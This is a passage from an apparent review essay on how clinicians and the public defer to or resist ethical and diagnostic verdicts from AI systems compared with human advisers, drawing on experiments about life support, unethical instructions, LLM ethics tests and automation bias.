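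In the last experiment, which is the most relevant to AI verdicts, 500 participants approved slightly more of nurses who defied the order when it came from an AI doctor than when it came from a human one (p = 0.03). A nurse who expects colleagues to side with her against a machine may find it easier to object. But the participants were rating a character in a story, and many people approve of defiance they would not attempt themselves.

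If these results carry over to hospitals, staff will resist AI advice to override a patient but will treat AI advice to respect a refusal much as they would treat a consultant's. The entry about the man with sepsis recommends respecting his refusal, so the stricter standard for AI would give him no extra protection, even if his delirium makes that recommendation wrong.

### Turning off life support

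Research on life support suggests the opposite for patients in long comas. Laakasuo and colleagues ran eight experiments with 5,837 people in total. Most of the experiments were about a man who has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human or robot doctor concludes that he will probably never wake, and then either turns off his life support or keeps it on.

In the first experiment, 628 English-speaking participants approved less of turning it off when the robot decided than when a human did, by 0.76 points on a seven-point scale. They approved of keeping it on equally whether a human or the robot decided. A Czech sample of 301 showed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.52 points for turning it off.

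Approval was also lower when the AI only gave advice. In two further experiments, one in Finnish and one in English, an AI or a senior doctor recommended turning off life support, and a human or a robot made the final decision. Approval was highest when both were human. Averaged over human and robot decision-makers, it was 0.57 points lower in the Finnish sample and 0.77 points lower in the English one when the recommendation came from an AI rather than a doctor. In an experiment with 1,154 people, approval also fell as machines took over more of the process, but again only when the decision was to turn life support off. A consultant who follows an AI's recommendation to stop treatment might therefore face objections that he would not face if a colleague had recommended it.

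The paper's abstract states that the asymmetry disappeared when a conscious patient asked to die, but the results are less clear. In this experiment, 830 participants read about a terminally ill man who struggles to breathe and repeatedly tells his doctor that he does not want to go on suffering. The doctor, who is either a human or a robot, never starts treatment, withdraws the respirator, relieves his pain in a way that kills him, or sedates him so that he dies. Participants approved of the robot significantly less than the human doctor in every version except withdrawal.

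Even for withdrawal, approval was an estimated 0.29 points higher for the human, with a plausible range from 0.11 points in the robot's favour to 0.70 in the human's. The initial analysis found no significant variation in the difference across the four versions. It seems safer to conclude that people approved of the robot less throughout, and that the experiment was too small to show whether a patient's request changes this.

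Never starting treatment is the closest match to a refused breathing tube, and people did penalise the robot for that. This conflicts with the forced-medication experiments, in which people did not penalise a robot for respecting a refusal. The stakes may explain the difference, because the patient in the medication story could manage without the drug, whereas the patient who never starts treatment dies. Nobody has tested a case in which the refusal itself is in doubt, so the two sets of experiments do not show how staff would react to an AI's recommendation not to intubate.

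Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people want an uncertain decision-maker to be cautious. Turning off life support for someone who might have woken is a worse mistake than continuing it for someone who never will, so people who doubt a machine's judgement would prefer it to continue treatment. If that is right, staff would scrutinise an AI most closely when it recommends stopping treatment, which would be useful because nobody can undo a wrong decision to stop after the patient has died.

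They tested whether doubt about competence explained the penalty, with 1,089 participants. When both doctors had excellent records, approval of the robot for turning life support off was no longer significantly lower (a difference of 0.15 points), but approval of it for keeping life support on now was lower (0.47 points). A good reputation seems to have moved the penalty from one decision to the other. Competence had not removed the penalty in the medication experiments either, so doubt about it can be only part of the explanation.

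Better explanations helped very little. In the final experiment, 1,097 people read about a robot doctor that turned off life support and described its method as either easy to explain or not. The explainable method raised approval by 0.21 points and accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The researchers calculated that a 12% gain in accuracy would make up for the lack of an explanation. But the robot explained only how its algorithm worked, for example as a decision tree, whereas a nurse who asks why treatment should stop wants to know why that is right for the patient. The experiment also didn't include a human doctor for comparison, so it cannot show whether poor explanations cause the asymmetry.

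The researchers describe all eight experiments as exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently. In the University of Turku's press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less*, Laakasuo calls it "still a scientific mystery" which decisions and situations produce the effect. A hospital therefore cannot rely on the effect as a safeguard, because it cannot predict which verdicts staff will resist.

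### Advisers and supervisors

Participants in these experiments judged someone else's decision. Myers and Everett instead studied trust in advisers, in four experiments with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read advice on dilemmas in which killing one person would save others. Half saw human advisers and the rest saw AI advisers. Some of the advice was utilitarian, meaning it favoured whatever would do the most good overall.

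Participants trusted the human advisers more than the AI ones, even when the advice was the same. They distrusted utilitarian advice from either source, and they expected an AI to be utilitarian. Clinical staff may therefore trust an AI less from the start in decisions about scarce beds or futile treatment, where they may suspect it of putting overall benefit before the individual patient.

Even when participants agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human. Staying wary of an AI after agreeing with it would be valuable on a ward, where it might give good advice for months before giving a bad verdict. However, this was only an expectation, and in Tolmeijer and colleagues' drone simulation, people overrode the AI less as they gained experience with it.

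Orders are a more demanding test, because the person who receives the order has to carry it out. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four experiments with 1,701 people. Participants in the first played a human resources officer at a company that was cutting salaries. Their supervisor, either an experienced manager or an AI program, also controlled their performance reviews and promotions. The supervisor told them to cut a single parent's pay by $4,151, more than the average cut, on the grounds that single parents take more days off. Participants recommended a cut before receiving this instruction and again afterwards.

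Participants followed the instruction less when it came from an AI supervisor than from a human one, and this held in the last experiment, which used real incentives. Lanz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how much of a mind participants saw in the supervisor. They examined this in the two middle experiments, one comparing two AI supervisors that differed in apparent mind and the other comparing two human ones. The difference also depended on participants' age and on how readily they usually comply without dissent. Their usual compliance matters for hospitals because junior staff may have learned to comply with whatever appears in the record.

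These experiments tested harmful compliance, because the instructions were plainly unethical. They suggest that people reject more bad orders when a machine gives them than when a person does. But clinical errors are seldom so obvious. Cutting someone's pay for being a single parent is clearly unfair, whereas advice to accept a confused patient's refusal of treatment may look like respect for his wishes even when it is wrong.

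People may also be more willing to challenge a machine. In the preprint *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues report three experiments in which participants imagined working for a human or an algorithmic leader. Participants were more willing to raise suggestions and concerns with the algorithm. Their answers suggest that they thought it fairer and therefore felt safer speaking up. Wang and colleagues had argued beforehand that an algorithm cannot lose face and will not label an employee a troublemaker. The results fit those of Venerina and colleagues, whose participants hid their disagreement from other people but hardly ever from an AI.

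The preference appeared for tasks that participants could see as a matter of reasoning, but not for emotional ones. Wang and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people doubt an algorithm can handle emotional work and so see less point in speaking up. Decisions about a dying patient involve both reasoning and emotion, so it is uncertain whether the preference would hold for them.

### How disapproval and deference can coexist

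People can distrust an adviser and still take its advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants advice on everyday dilemmas between their own interests and other people's. An LLM had written all of it, but some participants believed it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, yet the advice changed their judgements equally under either label. Krügel and colleagues had also found that the label made little difference in the trolley problem.

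In a second experiment, participants first used a real LLM that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or inappropriate answers. Neither the quality of those answers nor participants' trust in the LLM affected how persuasive its later moral advice was. A third experiment varied the reasons given for the advice. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while absurd reasons seem to have made it less persuasive.

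Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and accept it if it seems good enough. If so, distrust may not protect patients. A nurse who has seen the hospital's AI make foolish mistakes may still accept its next verdict because nothing in it looks odd. However, the participants were considering cases of everyday selfishness, and clinicians may take more care over a patient's life.

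The belief that machines lack minds can also have opposite effects. Hu and colleagues thought this belief explained why people were less outraged by an AI's discrimination and less willing to act against it. Lanz and colleagues used a similar belief to explain why people were less willing to carry out an AI's discriminatory instruction. The findings are compatible, because people may think a machine without a mind deserves both less blame and less obedience. Hu and colleagues' participants were onlookers, whereas those in the salary experiment would have done the harm themselves. On a ward, the doctor who is supposed to withhold the tube may therefore resist an AI's verdict more readily than a colleague who is only watching.

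People who strongly disapprove of a verdict may still not intervene if objecting is difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that staff rate their approval of a consultant's verdict at 5 out of 7 on average and of an AI's identical verdict at 4.24, the same drop as in the first life-support experiment. Suppose also that both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3. If people object whenever their approval falls below 3, about 6% will object to the consultant and 17% to the AI, a negative gap of 11 percentage points.

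Suppose objecting to the AI takes more effort, perhaps because nobody knows whom to call, so staff object only when their approval falls below 2. The share who object to the AI drops to about 4%, and the gap becomes slightly positive, although staff still think worse of the AI's verdict. Someone who surveyed only approval would have expected staff to be more likely to challenge the AI.

The studies therefore have to be compared by what they measured.

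| Study | What researchers measured | Who took part | Response to the machine, compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laakasuo and colleagues, forced medication | Approval of a nurse's decision | Library visitors and online participants | Less approval for forcing medicine; little difference for respecting a refusal |
| Laakasuo and colleagues, life support | Approval of a medical decision | Members of the public | Less approval for turning it off; usually no difference for keeping it on |
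| Myers and Everett | Trust in a moral adviser | Members of the public | Less trust |
| Landes and colleagues | Change in one's own judgement after advice | Online participants | No difference |
| Lanz and colleagues | Following an unethical instruction | People playing employees | Less obedience |
| Wang and colleagues | Willingness to raise concerns with a leader | People imagining a workplace | More willingness on reasoning tasks; no difference on emotional ones |

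None of these experiments set out to test clinical staff, and most involved a single encounter with a machine. Approval ratings are the weakest guide to whether staff would intervene against a machine's verdict. Trust ratings are hardly better, because people who trusted the AI less still followed its advice.

Lanz and colleagues recorded how participants responded to unethical instructions, which is the closest comparison to a doctor declining to carry out an AI's verdict. Refusing stops the action in much the same way in both cases. But the participants could resist by entering a smaller pay cut, without telling anyone that the supervisor was wrong. Research on raising concerns with an algorithmic leader is closer to objecting aloud, but those participants only imagined doing it.

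In both studies, people dealt directly with the machine. The night nurse who doubts an AI's entry would instead have to persuade the people acting on it, who may include the consultant. If he has already accepted the verdict, she has to contradict him, and he can take offence even though the software cannot.

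## The view that some deference is deserved

Deference to an AI's ethical verdicts is less worrying if the verdicts are usually sound. A team that challenges the AI less often than it challenges a consultant may simply have noticed that the AI is wrong less often, in which case a positive intervention gap reflects good judgement. A reliable AI adviser would also give the same answer to the same case whoever was on duty, and staff could consult it at night, when the hospital's ethicist is unavailable.

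Needless objections also harm patients. If the man with sepsis had capacity when he refused the tube, a colleague whose objection gets him intubated has overridden a competent adult. Even an objection that fails may harm him, because a team still arguing about the tube may be slower to ease his breathlessness. Research on speaking up gives little idea how common such harm is, because the studies described earlier looked at whether staff voiced safety concerns that were usually justified.

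### When an objection is worth making

A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let p be the probability that a verdict is wrong, H the harm of leaving a wrong verdict standing, and C the harm of challenging a right one. If a challenge always corrects a wrong verdict, which is a generous assumption, staff should object when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

If H is nine times C, staff should object whenever the verdict has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI errs in 5% of such cases and the consultant in 20%, staff with no other information should challenge every verdict from the consultant and none from the AI. The intervention gap would be 100 percentage points, the largest possible, and patients would be better off for it.

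But staff usually do know something else. Suppose the night nurse heard the man make a confused remark about the ward, and that she was ten times as likely to hear it if the AI's verdict is wrong as if it is right. The odds that the AI is wrong then rise from 1:19 (5%) to 10:19 (about 34%), so she should object despite the AI's excellent record.

The threshold also depends on the kind of objection. Asking who assessed the man's capacity takes a minute. If a wrong verdict would do 99 times as much harm as that delay, the question is worth asking whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. Staff with a very reliable adviser would therefore have good reason not to overturn its verdicts on a hunch, but little reason to withhold questions.

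All of this depends on p, which hospitals do not know for any AI. Tests of LLMs give some idea of it, but they suggest that p differs between cases that a rule or an expert panel can settle and cases on which doctors disagree.

### Flat answers to clear cases

Daniel Sokol's *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025) contains one of the most favourable results. Sokol, a medical ethicist and barrister, helped develop a 22-scenario honesty test for doctors, with up to two points for each scenario. Six professors of medical ethics who are also doctors decided the correct answers. In May 2025, ChatGPT's o3 model scored 43 out of 44, while 139 fourth-year medical students averaged 39.8 and 19 medico-legal advisers and paralegals averaged 39.4. Most clinicians who have taken the test on Sokol's ethics course scored between 39 and 42.

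Sokol illustrates the test with a discarded scenario about a doctor who has no insurance for a private operation. ChatGPT advised referring the patient to a suitable colleague. It rejected operating uninsured, even with the patient's consent, because a patient cannot waive the doctor's legal duty to have cover. The case is clear, and a more hesitant answer would have been worse because it would have suggested that operating uninsured was open to debate.

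ChatGPT scored only three or four points higher than people who already scored about 90%, and it took the test once. The clinicians were on a remedial course, so they may not be typical of their profession. All the scenarios concerned truth-telling, and ChatGPT only had to choose among options that experts had written. A clinician who types a case into a chatbot has to decide which facts to mention and which question to ask.

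ChatGPT's one mistake was to overlook that a requirement was mandatory. It corrected itself when Sokol pointed this out, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to question an AI's verdict. But Sokol does not report challenging any of its correct answers, so it may have changed its answer because he objected as much as because he was right. He considers ChatGPT a credible ethics adviser but recommends a human second opinion on important matters.

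Other models did much worse on cases about patient autonomy. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, gave three LLMs and five physicians 44 hypothetical yes-or-no cases on matters such as capacity, confidentiality and refusal of treatment. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority answer in 27 cases (61%), Llama 3.1 in 26 (59%) and Gemini 1.5 in 22 (50%, the rate expected from random guessing).

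The models, however, agreed with one another almost as closely as the physicians did (κ = 0.73 against 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they were not answering at random. A clinician who compared two models' answers would often have found that they matched each other but not the physicians' answers.

The researchers then reworked their prompts until the models' scores stopped improving, at between 38 and 40 out of 44. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a better prompt can depend on the user having already found the ethical difficulty. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. Asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini's answer was yes, on the grounds that the operation was in her best interest. The answer changed to no when the researchers asked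 whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority".

Mugu and colleagues also tested the improved prompts on the same 44 cases they had used to develop them, so the higher scores may not carry over to new cases. A model that disagrees with five physicians isn't necessarily wrong, although Gemini's first answer about the girl plainly was. The developers of all three models have since released several newer generations, which may do much better.

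A model can also misjudge a case because it resembles a famous one. In July 2025, Mount Sinai, a New York health system, described a study by Soffer and colleagues that tested LLMs on well-known ethics cases with a crucial fact changed. In the usual version of one case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. The researchers changed the case to say that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. Mount Sinai's account gives no figures for individual models, so the error may have been common in weaker models and rare in stronger ones.

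Staff who had spoken to the parents would spot this mistake at once. The same kind of error could be harder to see in the case of the man with sepsis, because apart from his delirium, his case resembles the textbook one of a competent adult refusing treatment. An AI that treated it as the textbook case would produce the same entry that appears in his notes, and colleagues would be less likely to question that entry because the AI does well on textbook cases.

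### Flat answers to contested cases

When doctors disagree about a case, researchers have no agreed answer to mark a model against, but they can check whether its advice changes for reasons that should not matter. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, comparing LLMs with samples of 285, 474 and 491 people. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would bring better results, the LLMs tended to prefer inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the LLMs, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was worded the other way round.

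Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that the patterns held across different models and ways of prompting them, though a preprint of the study lists GPT-4o as an exception to the "no" bias.

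In the man's case, a bias towards "no" could support either decision. If a doctor asks whether his refusal is valid, "no" means that the team may intubate him. If she asks whether the team should intubate him, "no" means that it should not. A bias towards inaction would favour withholding the tube before intubation and leaving it in afterwards. A doctor who asked only once would see a clear answer and have no sign that her wording or timing had affected it.

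More recent models may still lean towards "no" on medical questions, but the evidence is ambiguous. In the audit by Mitsuyama and colleagues, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 answered "yes" to between 39% and 44% of the questions, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B to 17%. The researchers did not reverse the questions or decide which answers were right, so the models may have often said "no" because many scenarios proposed something dubious.

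The audit is more informative about how much a verdict depends on the model. All five models gave usable answers to 59 cases. In 13 of these, Llama-3-8B was the only model to disagree. The other four disagreed among themselves in another 14, or about 24% of the 59. In those 14 cases, a team could have received a flat "yes" or a flat "no" depending on which software its hospital had bought.

Asking the same model again would rarely have revealed this, because each model gave the same answer all three times in at least 85% of cases. Disagreement between models was not a dependable sign of difficulty either. Pairs of models agreed 75% of the time on cases the researchers had rated easy and 80% of the time on hard ones, although only eight were rated hard.

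A low error rate is a poor argument for deference in contested cases. A team can come to trust an AI on questions about insurance or parental consent because somebody can check its answers against a rule. If reasonable doctors would disagree about a case, there may be no error to count, and an unqualified verdict mainly shows the team the model's values, which the patient or his family may not share.

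### Hedged answers that always land on the same side

An AI can avoid flat answers by acknowledging that a case is hard, but the acknowledgement may make little difference to what it recommends. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025), in *Crocodile Tears*, examined this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 15 times on choices of three types:

- Taboo trade-offs set a moral value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit.
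- Routine trade-offs involve only ordinary values, such as higher pay against a shorter commute.
- Tragic trade-offs set two moral values against each other. In one, a company can afford to make its factory safer for workers or to reduce the pollution it causes, but not both.

The models rated tragic trade-offs about twice as difficult as taboo ones (on average, 4.69 versus 2.30). Yet they chose the same option in 52 of 60 tragic trials, declined to choose in six and chose the other option in two. People split roughly evenly on such choices. The models also rated routine trade-offs as difficult, but declined to choose in 31 of those 60 trials.

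Hubbard and colleagues worry that users will trust a model because it appears to agonise over a decision, even though it would almost always reach the same one. In the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), Kidd calls the models' ambivalence "purely superficial" but acknowledges that the chatbots they tested are now outdated.

That judgement seems too harsh for the evidence. The models marked their choices on a scale where lower numbers meant a stronger preference for option 1. They averaged 2.65 for tragic trade-offs and 1.48 for taboo ones, so they did express a weaker preference when they rated a choice as harder. There were only two tragic scenarios, neither clinical, and the models preferred option 1 in both. Option 1 also beat option 2 by 26 to 3 in the routine trade-offs, so the models may partly have been favouring whichever option came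 first.

A larger, more recent study avoids most of these problems. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations in random order. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily. Twenty-five physicians in the United States answered each case once, and 12 LLMs, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each case ten times.

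In a typical case, the physicians split about 18 to 7. A typical model made the same choice at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Models were no more likely to vary their answers on the cases that divided physicians most (the average correlation was −0.005). Yet the models' written replies usually discussed values on both sides before making a recommendation. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one of the two options in about 99% of replies.

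The tendency to discuss both sides and then choose consistently therefore also appears in models newer than those Hubbard and colleagues tested. But even the models that Chandak and colleagues tested date from 2025, so it is unclear whether models released in 2026 behave the same way.

Consistency is not a fault in itself. The study compares repeated answers from one model with single answers from 25 physicians, and a physician who answered the same case ten times might also choose the same option every time. If the man with sepsis had been one of the typical cases, his treatment could have depended on whether one of the 18 physicians or one of the seven who chose differently was on duty. An adviser that treats similar patients alike would make treatment depend less on who is on duty.

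If a whole hospital relied on one model, the same priorities would apply to every patient, and the answers that a minority of its physicians would have given might disappear from its practice. A consultant with unusual views affects only his own patients, and colleagues who know him can allow for his views.

Chandak and colleagues estimated these priorities from the choices themselves. Physicians checked labels showing whether each recommendation promoted (+1), violated (−1) or was neutral towards (0) four values: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. The researchers subtracted one recommendation's labels from the other's to get a difference Δ for each value. They then found the weights w that best predicted how often a model or physician chose the first recommendation:

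log-odds of choosing the first recommendation = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Someone who regularly chooses the recommendation that promotes autonomy, even when it compromises other values, gets a high weight for autonomy. The researchers scaled the weights to add up to 100%. Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models were no further from the physicians as a group than most individual physicians were.

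The exact shares are uncertain. When other physicians relabelled the recommendations, pairs of physicians agreed only 59% of the time, and the highest-ranked value changed for half the models. GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro still differed most from the physicians. If a hospital adopted one of these, the model might recommend overriding patients' wishes more often than the hospital's doctors would, but this would be hard to notice from a single reply that mentioned both sides.

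The study also partly tests whether models take account of changed facts. In three models, rewording the details that bore on the values at stake changed fewer than 9% of decisions, while reversing the ethical meaning of those details changed 23%. The researchers regard this as a strong response, but about three-quarters of decisions stayed the same, some no doubt because the rest of the case still supported the original answer. If a doctor corrected the entry about the man's delirium and asked again, an unchanged verdict would not necessarily mean that the delirium was unimportant.

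### Does flat wording itself make people defer?

People might defer to a flat verdict simply because it sounds confident. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* cites earlier evidence that people judge advisers' expertise partly by how confident they seem. The paper reports a follow-up by Krügel and colleagues to their trolley experiment. They ran the follow-up in May 2023 and analysed responses from 1,269 people in the United States. Participants read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five people. The advice was either a single clear recommendation or the same recommendation with several sentences of argument, and participants believed it came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser.

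| Source and form of advice | Judged pushing right after advice to push | Judged pushing right after advice not to push | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The direction of the advice made a large difference in every row. Including an argument made no significant difference, whichever adviser participants thought they had. If anything, ChatGPT's recommendations had slightly more influence without an argument than with one. Every participant received advice, so the experiment shows how far apart the two recommendations pushed people's judgements, but not how far either moved them from what they would have thought without advice.

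Participants found advice with an argument more plausible but were no more likely to follow it. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who thought the same words came from a moral adviser. The researchers suspect that participants welcomed any way out of the dilemma and then looked for a justification. Since they saw ChatGPT as having less moral authority, they may have justified following it by finding its advice more plausible. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not test it directly.

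Experiments on unexplained advice have had mixed results. Landes and colleagues also found that good reasons did not make moral advice more influential, whereas Venerina and colleagues found that an AI had much less influence when it gave no reasons. Participants in Venerina and colleagues' study had to answer aloud straight after the AI, so they may have wanted a reason they could repeat. None of these studies found that unexplained advice had significantly more influence than explained advice. An unexplained entry in the man's record may be persuasive, but probably no more so than the same entry with a paragraph of explanation.

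None of these experiments tested advice that expressed doubt. In the bridge experiment, the recommendation given without reasons was as definite as the one given with them, and no participant read advice to push the stranger that also described the case as finely balanced. It is therefore unclear whether clinical staff would be more willing to object to a hedged verdict than to a definite one. By the time of the experiment, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley problem and no longer recommended either choice, so the researchers reused its answers from the original experiment.

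Reasons may protect patients even if they do not affect how readily people accept a verdict. An entry that read "Refusal valid: patient oriented and consistent" would contain a claim that the night nurse knows to be false. She could correct it without arguing about ethics, and her colleagues could check it by talking to the man.

An AI's expressions of doubt would help staff only if they were more common in cases that warrant doubt. If it discusses both sides of every dilemma in much the same way, staff may learn to read only the recommendation. They would then give much the same weight to its answers about a delirious man's refusal and an uninsured surgeon.

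## What clinical staff do when an AI is wrong

Even a very reliable AI adviser will sometimes be wrong, and the patient then depends on staff to notice and object. Most of the experiments described so far tested members of the public, but researchers have also given clinicians wrong advice from an AI. The advice was nearly always about a diagnosis or a treatment, because experts can agree in advance which answers are wrong. These experiments show how often trained staff miss an AI's error, but most had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether staff would have caught the same error more often from a colleague.

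### Identical advice under two labels

*Do as AI say*, published in 2021, compared physicians who believed they were getting advice from an AI with physicians who believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Human experts had prepared all of the advice. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis for each. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong.

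Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, about half the drop when the advice was wrong (1.00 points). The label did not significantly affect the other physicians' ratings or either group's diagnoses. Both groups were much more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, by about 40% for the radiologists and 38% for the others, and the label did not significantly change this difference.

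Some physicians seemed much easier to mislead than others. Among the radiologists, about 28% misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with wrong advice, and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, about 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% got both right. Nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so the physicians might have made some of these mistakes anyway.

A radiologist who says an AI's advice is poor may therefore follow it as readily as a colleague's. Landes and colleagues found the same with moral advice. The physicians also felt less confident about their wrong diagnoses than about their right ones, so some of them probably had doubts they did not act on.

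The experiment was small enough that it could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points between the labels. Each physician received two wrong suggestions, so the radiologists gave only about 140 answers to wrong advice under each label.

### Whether the source of a wrong answer matters

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six invented cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT when making their diagnoses. Its suggestions contained no errors for one group, but the researchers deliberately inserted clinically significant errors for the other. The second group scored 14 points lower for diagnostic reasoning.

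According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT. The others never saw the errors. If the 14-point difference came entirely from the physicians who consulted it, they lost about 20 points on average, despite their training.

Qazi and colleagues presented this as automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source lowers physicians' scores. The disagreement comes down to a comparison that the trial did not include:

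AI-specific harm = (score with right AI advice − score with wrong AI advice) − (score with right human advice − score with wrong human advice)

The trial measured only the effect of wrong AI advice, which lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. If a colleague's wrong advice also lowers their scores by 14 points, none of the harm is specific to AI. If it lowers them by 4, the other 10 points are specific to AI. If it lowers them by 20, physicians resist an AI's errors better than a colleague's. The trial's result is compatible with all three possibilities.

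Both sides could be right, because they may be answering different questions. Physicians can show automation bias towards an LLM and still treat a colleague's wrong answer the same way, which would be over-reliance without an intervention gap. That would call for a different remedy, because training that warned staff specifically about AI would not address their equal readiness to believe a confident consultant.

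*Do as AI say* measured both brackets and found no significant difference between them, which supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. But its participants saw a suggested diagnosis beside an X-ray rather than a fluent chatbot reply. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that the assured language of such systems makes automation bias more likely, though it found no study that tested this directly. Repeating the trial with a third and fourth group, who received the same right or wrong text from a supposed colleague, would nearly settle the question for diagnosis.

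An AI could also do more harm than colleagues without being any more persuasive, because staff consult it more often. Suppose a junior doctor asks a senior colleague about one case in ten and an AI about seven in ten. If both are wrong equally often and she is equally likely to follow advice from either, she will act on seven times as many of the AI's errors as of the colleague's. A study that compared her responses to single pieces of advice would find no difference between the two.

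### How staff miss errors they could have found

Experience helps clinicians spot an AI's mistakes, but even experienced clinicians can be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, a supposed AI suggested a category on the standard scale for how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

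| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the groups of radiologists performed almost identically, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have concluded that experience made no difference. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. However, they had just seen ten right suggestions in a row, and staff on a real ward might soon stop trusting a system that was wrong in 30% of cases.

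Two other studies found that wrong AI advice misled less experienced people more. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found that advice on ear infections, presented as coming from an AI, misled medical students the most and had less effect on clinicians with more experience.

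Staff may accept an AI's error even when the evidence against it is on the same screen. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients on a remote monitoring display and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. The display always showed vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions it also showed an AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency, the AI's annotations of the relevant data, or both.

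Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which presumably means that participants were more worried about stable patients than about those in danger. Participants also assessed patients without AI help, and they did better that way than with a badly wrong prediction.

The annotations did little to prevent this, even when they did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that it "swept everything else away". The record of the man with sepsis might likewise contain three notes that he was disoriented directly below the line "Refusal valid". Colleagues who read that line first may give the notes too little weight.

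In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians reviewed 21 short cases, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly.

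Participants accepted 50% of the AI's wrong recommendations, even though they trusted these about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale than the right ones. They also rejected 16% of the right recommendations. Their trust declined only slightly over the session, although the AI was wrong more often than right. Not all of this was over-reliance, since most participants were nurses, whose work does not usually include making diagnoses, and some of the errors may have been beyond their training.

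Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) set physicians a simpler learning task in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it.

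The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients, for whom the AI had recommended it, and to 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50. On average, they overrated the drug for the supposedly sensitive group, at 69.5, and were nearly right for the others, at 51.

At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 supposedly sensitive patients would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. Anyone who counted only recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right, but the difference arose because physicians had followed its advice.

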